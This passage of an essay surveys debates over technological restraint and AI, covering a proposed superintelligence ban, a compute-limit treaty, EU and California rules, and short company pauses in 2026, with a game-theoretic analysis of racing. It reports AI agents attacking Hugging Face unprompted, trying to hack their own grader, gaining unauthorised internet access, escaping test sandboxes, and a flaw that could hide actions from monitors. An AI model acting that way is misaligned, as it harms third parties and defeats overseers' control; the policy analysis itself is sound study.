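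Cremer and Kemp say that the field seems committed to technological determinism, the belief that technology will advance whatever people choose. This description fits Verdoux well, who wrote that humanity had passed the point of no return. It fits Bostrom less well, despite his completion conjecture, because he advocates differential development, which would be pointless if nobody could change the order of inventions. Cremer and Kemp are more convincing about the effect of such beliefs. If researchers and officials assume that restraint is hopeless, they may never try it, and the lack of restraint will then seem to confirm their assumption.

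Their remedy is to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good, use a wider range of methods, and let the public deliberate about what risks to take. They call the chance that a response will do more harm than good "response risk". The physicist Adrian Kent had made a narrower version of the complaint in 2000, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He was writing about particle experiments that might, in theory, have destroyed the planet, and objected that the scientists the laboratories happened to consult were deciding how much risk was acceptable for everyone.

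One reply is that an unpopular view can be correct, which Cremer and Kemp accept. Voters are also no better than specialists at estimating the chance of an accident, and public opposition has sometimes blocked technologies that would have saved lives. But knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't tell experts how much risk other people should bear for the sake of a posthuman future, and the public has as much authority on that question as they do.

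Ćirković complains that Kirsch's humanism gives no voice to future generations, who cannot vote. The same objection applies to transhumanism, because whoever designed the first posthumans would choose the abilities and motives of people who did not yet exist, and might do so without asking anyone else.

### Torres's change of mind

Torres had called the 2009 endorsement of transhumanism tentative, and later abandoned it. In a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, they argued that the wish to fulfil humanity's long-term potential had become dangerous because it could justify neglecting people alive now and taking extreme measures for an imagined future. They also argued that technology had created most of the risk, and that developing ever more powerful technology was more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

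Torres was already pessimistic about technology in the Verdoux paper, but later stopped believing that enhancement was the least dangerous way forward. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenics and urged researchers to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a person's. They wanted engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, which they can test for safety. This would give up one goal and let the rest of computer science continue, an option that the Verdoux paper had left out of its comparison.

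## Which responses are being tried on advanced AI?

Intelligent machines were one of the three dangers in Joy's essay, and people have now proposed or tried almost every response to them except primitivism. Campaigners want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and governments have begun to regulate the largest developers. In 2026 the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also briefly stopped some of their own work, which gives some evidence of how competing companies behave when one of them slows down.

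### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

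In principle, a ban on superintelligence would give up much less than Joy proposed, since it would allow every weaker kind of AI. But nobody can say exactly which system would be the first superintelligence, so the ban would have to stop developers at some lower level of capability. The lower that level, the more people would give up.

The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The institute, a Californian nonprofit, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. The treaty would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor training above 10²². Outside analysts estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit. People could keep using existing systems that were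 safe.

Inspectors would mainly track chips. Training a large system takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and owners would have to keep any group of more than about 16 advanced ones in a monitored facility. A small hidden group would do little harm because it would take years to reach the treaty's limit. A leading chip of 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would need a month.

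Chips give regulators something to control, as plutonium does for nuclear weapons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also sees the narrow chip supply chain as an important source of leverage. But better methods keep reducing the computing that a given AI ability requires, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same. If the computing required fell by a factor of three each year, then after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes over 200 times as many.

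The draft treaty therefore bans some research too. Inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so they would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Joy faced the same problem when he proposed limits on knowledge. The institute concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### Laws in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales.

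California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November. A $1 million fine would not deter such a company from anything it badly wanted to do, so the law depends mostly on publicity.

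Public disclosure works only if the published documents are accurate and complete. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. He also doubts that anyone could specify risk reports in a way that would stop a determined company from gaming them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy in which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A system of ratings and assignments would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

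### Giving defenders a head start

OpenAI tried a form of differential technological development in September 2026, when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It said Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers before widening access. The order of access matters because the same skill can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or a defender to repair.

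In one case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time. They later released one, which protects only people who install it, and published a record of the flaw after OpenAI disclosed it to them.

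Defenders have time to prepare only until someone else offers the same abilities without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That may be enough time to repair the most important software, but probably not every old machine in a hospital or power station.

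Restricting customers also does nothing about dangers inside the company. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that nobody had asked the agents to attack this target, and that they also tried to hack into the system grading their performance.

### Anthropic's pledge

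Companies that favour development under safeguards usually write their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add precautions as its models become more capable, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Until February 2026, the policy also included a pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

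The reasoning behind this resembles More's objection that partial bans restrain only responsible people. But the new policy allows Anthropic to continue without adequate safeguards when the race is closest, which is when every company has the strongest reason to neglect safety. The episode also shows that a voluntary policy gives little protection, since the company that made it can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

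### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first paused training a month after the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The pause covered one kind of training for two weeks, though OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training and most internal use of its best models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape onto the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, after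 repairing the flaws and tightening its monitoring.

Anthropic's pause differed in that no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the company's chief executive announced steps towards slowing its work. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a new model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

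| Company | What it stopped | Duration | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Caution about the model, by Anthropic's account | General work continued, and the company later released newer versions |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Training resumed, including the largest run |
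| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its best models | 11 days in September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | None, according to the company | Smaller research projects continued |

These are short delays in a field that is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and continued at that doubled rate for the year's other 46 weeks, Anthropic would still advance 77% faster than before. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued, so the real loss is smaller. But Anthropic has also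 moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more, which could matter for longer than the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, so outsiders can't confirm that it moved. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October investor filing. That makes the claim more credible, as the author concedes, because a false statement there carries legal risk, but it also makes the announcement less of a surprise sacrifice. New models went on sale on 9 November, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though funds tracking a stock index had to buy shares that day because the index was adding the company.

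Kurzweil, More and others argued that competition makes restraint futile. The pauses count against the strongest version of that claim, because two companies stopped valuable work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But every pause was short enough not to lose the race, so they don't show that a company would stop for two years while its competitors overtook it. They also involved a few companies whose managers could halt the work with a single instruction, which nobody could do for thousands of small biology laboratories.

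The pauses also do not show how much safer anyone became. OpenAI found and repaired real weaknesses, which is better evidence of improved safety than good intentions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had corrected all the flaws the two organisations found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's pauses followed failures, as earlier pauses in biology did.

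### Slowing down without stopping

In his September essay, Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under his plan, which shares its name with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

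Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Elon Musk, who runs one of the companies, said that research was unlikely to slow but that developers could withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but a company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

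Amodei's November proposals address this process more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable, and he wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If each model took 90 days to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The rule also exempts safety research, and for now Anthropic decides what counts as safety.

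Outside evaluators could check such decisions, but companies have been reluctant to show them everything. Mowshowitz says evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In 2000, Joy expected the same conflict between outside checks and intellectual property. Google, whose head of AI research had supported Amodei's plan, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to a news item reposted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

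Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the simple ones available then. He now hopes to gain a year or two for that research. Bostrom's advice to develop a capable system quickly and then pause rests on a similar idea. But if each additional year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, six extra weeks for the whole industry would lower it by only about 0.1 points.

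### Does each side have to race?

Carlsmith defends restraint by arguing that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if developers slow down enough to make their systems safe. He concludes that people who reject any serious slowdown are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. The argument has force even for someone who thinks those scenarios are unlikely, as long as preparing the option to slow down doesn't require too much sacrifice.

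He also thinks the usual argument that each rival will race whatever the other does may be too pessimistic. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. In the last case, the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries want.

Let extinction be worth 0 to a country and its own victory 1. Suppose that a shared order is worth the average of its own victory and the other country's, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of winning. Carlsmith's example does not include these last two assumptions. The table gives the average value to the first country.

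| What the countries do | If the rival's victory is worth 0.5 | If the rival's victory is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Only the first country rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, the first country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and rush if it expects its rival to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Inspections that make each side slightly more confident that the other will hold back could therefore change what both do. In the right-hand column, the country should rush whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither rushed. With Carlsmith's risks, this happens whenever the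 rival's victory is worth less than about a ninth as much as the country's own.

The prospects for restraint depend heavily on how much each side fears living under the other, and also on both sides believing in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government which thinks the risk is imaginary will rush regardless and will not want an agreement.

His doubts are mostly about how restraint would be carried out. A company that slows down alone can do so only until it loses its lead. A group of countries can slow down for longer, but the body that enforces their agreement might concentrate dangerous amounts of power, or leave an authoritarian state ahead. A badly designed pause might also provoke a political backlash, or let unused advances build up and then be put to use all at once. He is more hopeful about national regulation, and thinks it reasonable to ask AI developers for safety cases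 at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations. He disagrees with campaigners who would abandon technical safety research to work only on restraint, because a pause is most useful if people use it to learn how to make AI safe.

### Competition with China

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would therefore restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead would give American developers more time to be careful.

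Measures that make it safer for America to slow down may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race might be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

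Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a country need not drop its safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that speed gives only a brief advantage, noting that the American lead over China in measured AI performance fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He says that clear rules can help companies, citing a study which found that new financial firms in British-style "sandboxes", where they operate under a regulator's supervision, raised 15% more funding. He also argues that careless development makes a country less safe, because enemies and criminals will soon have the same tools.

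His last point is the strongest. A lead does little good if a rival can steal the model, and Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for its delay. His point about funding is much weaker, because supervision that attracts investors is very different from a rule that stops a company training its best product. The shrinking gap shows that a lead won by abandoning safety would not last, but it also suggests that a country that slowed down alone could quickly fall behind.

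Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Amodei. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so a national slowdown cannot be enough. He wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible to show China they are serious, while their government tries to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan fits the stag hunt well because America would find out whether China will cooperate before assuming that it won't. However, the pause could use up much of the lead before the talks fail.

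### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that governments can prepare without deciding yet how strict to be. Governments would spend heavily on experts, testing facilities, legal powers and access to information, but would avoid burdensome rules until these were clearly needed. Winter and Bullock think a programme with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth paying for, given how much is at stake.

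They reject a ban because authoritarian states would probably continue the research, AI might help prevent other catastrophes, and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, the United States passed a law on home audio taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also say a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But they don't trust the market alone either, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

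This is a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because it reduces the time between recognising a danger and acting on it. It also resembles Carlsmith's wish to build the brakes before deciding whether to use them. It is hard to know when to use them. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and people who have seen the same events since still disagree about whether the moment has come. If AI speeds up its own development, governments will also have less time to act once the evidence is clear.

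### Would aligned AI be safe?

Most of these proposals aim to give researchers time to align AI systems with human intentions. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, doubts that alignment would remove the danger. He thinks the main question is how much power a superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, whether a person or the system itself. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if a dictator or a cult like Aum Shinrikyo controlled it.

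Superintelligence might also discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap methods that a small group could use to cause a global catastrophe. He expects superintelligence to bring such discoveries, which are close to Bostrom's black ball, sooner. A company can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't help if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards, or if another developer never adds them. Once a recipe is public, anyone can follow it without AI.

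Nielsen is right that alignment alone is not enough, but it would remove one of the largest dangers, a system acting against everyone's wishes. An aligned system could also help people find defences. Whether it would help defenders more than attackers depends on who has it and what they ask it to do, so people would still need to control access to dangerous materials and methods.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. They worry that even an obedient system could become too advanced for people to understand. Such limits might also reduce the damage a malicious owner could do, but somebody would have to measure the abilities of every leading system and stop developers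 who crossed a threshold too early. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's similar plan because it would make the regulator a single point of failure. A regulator that could hold back everyone else's AI would need strict limits on its own use of it.
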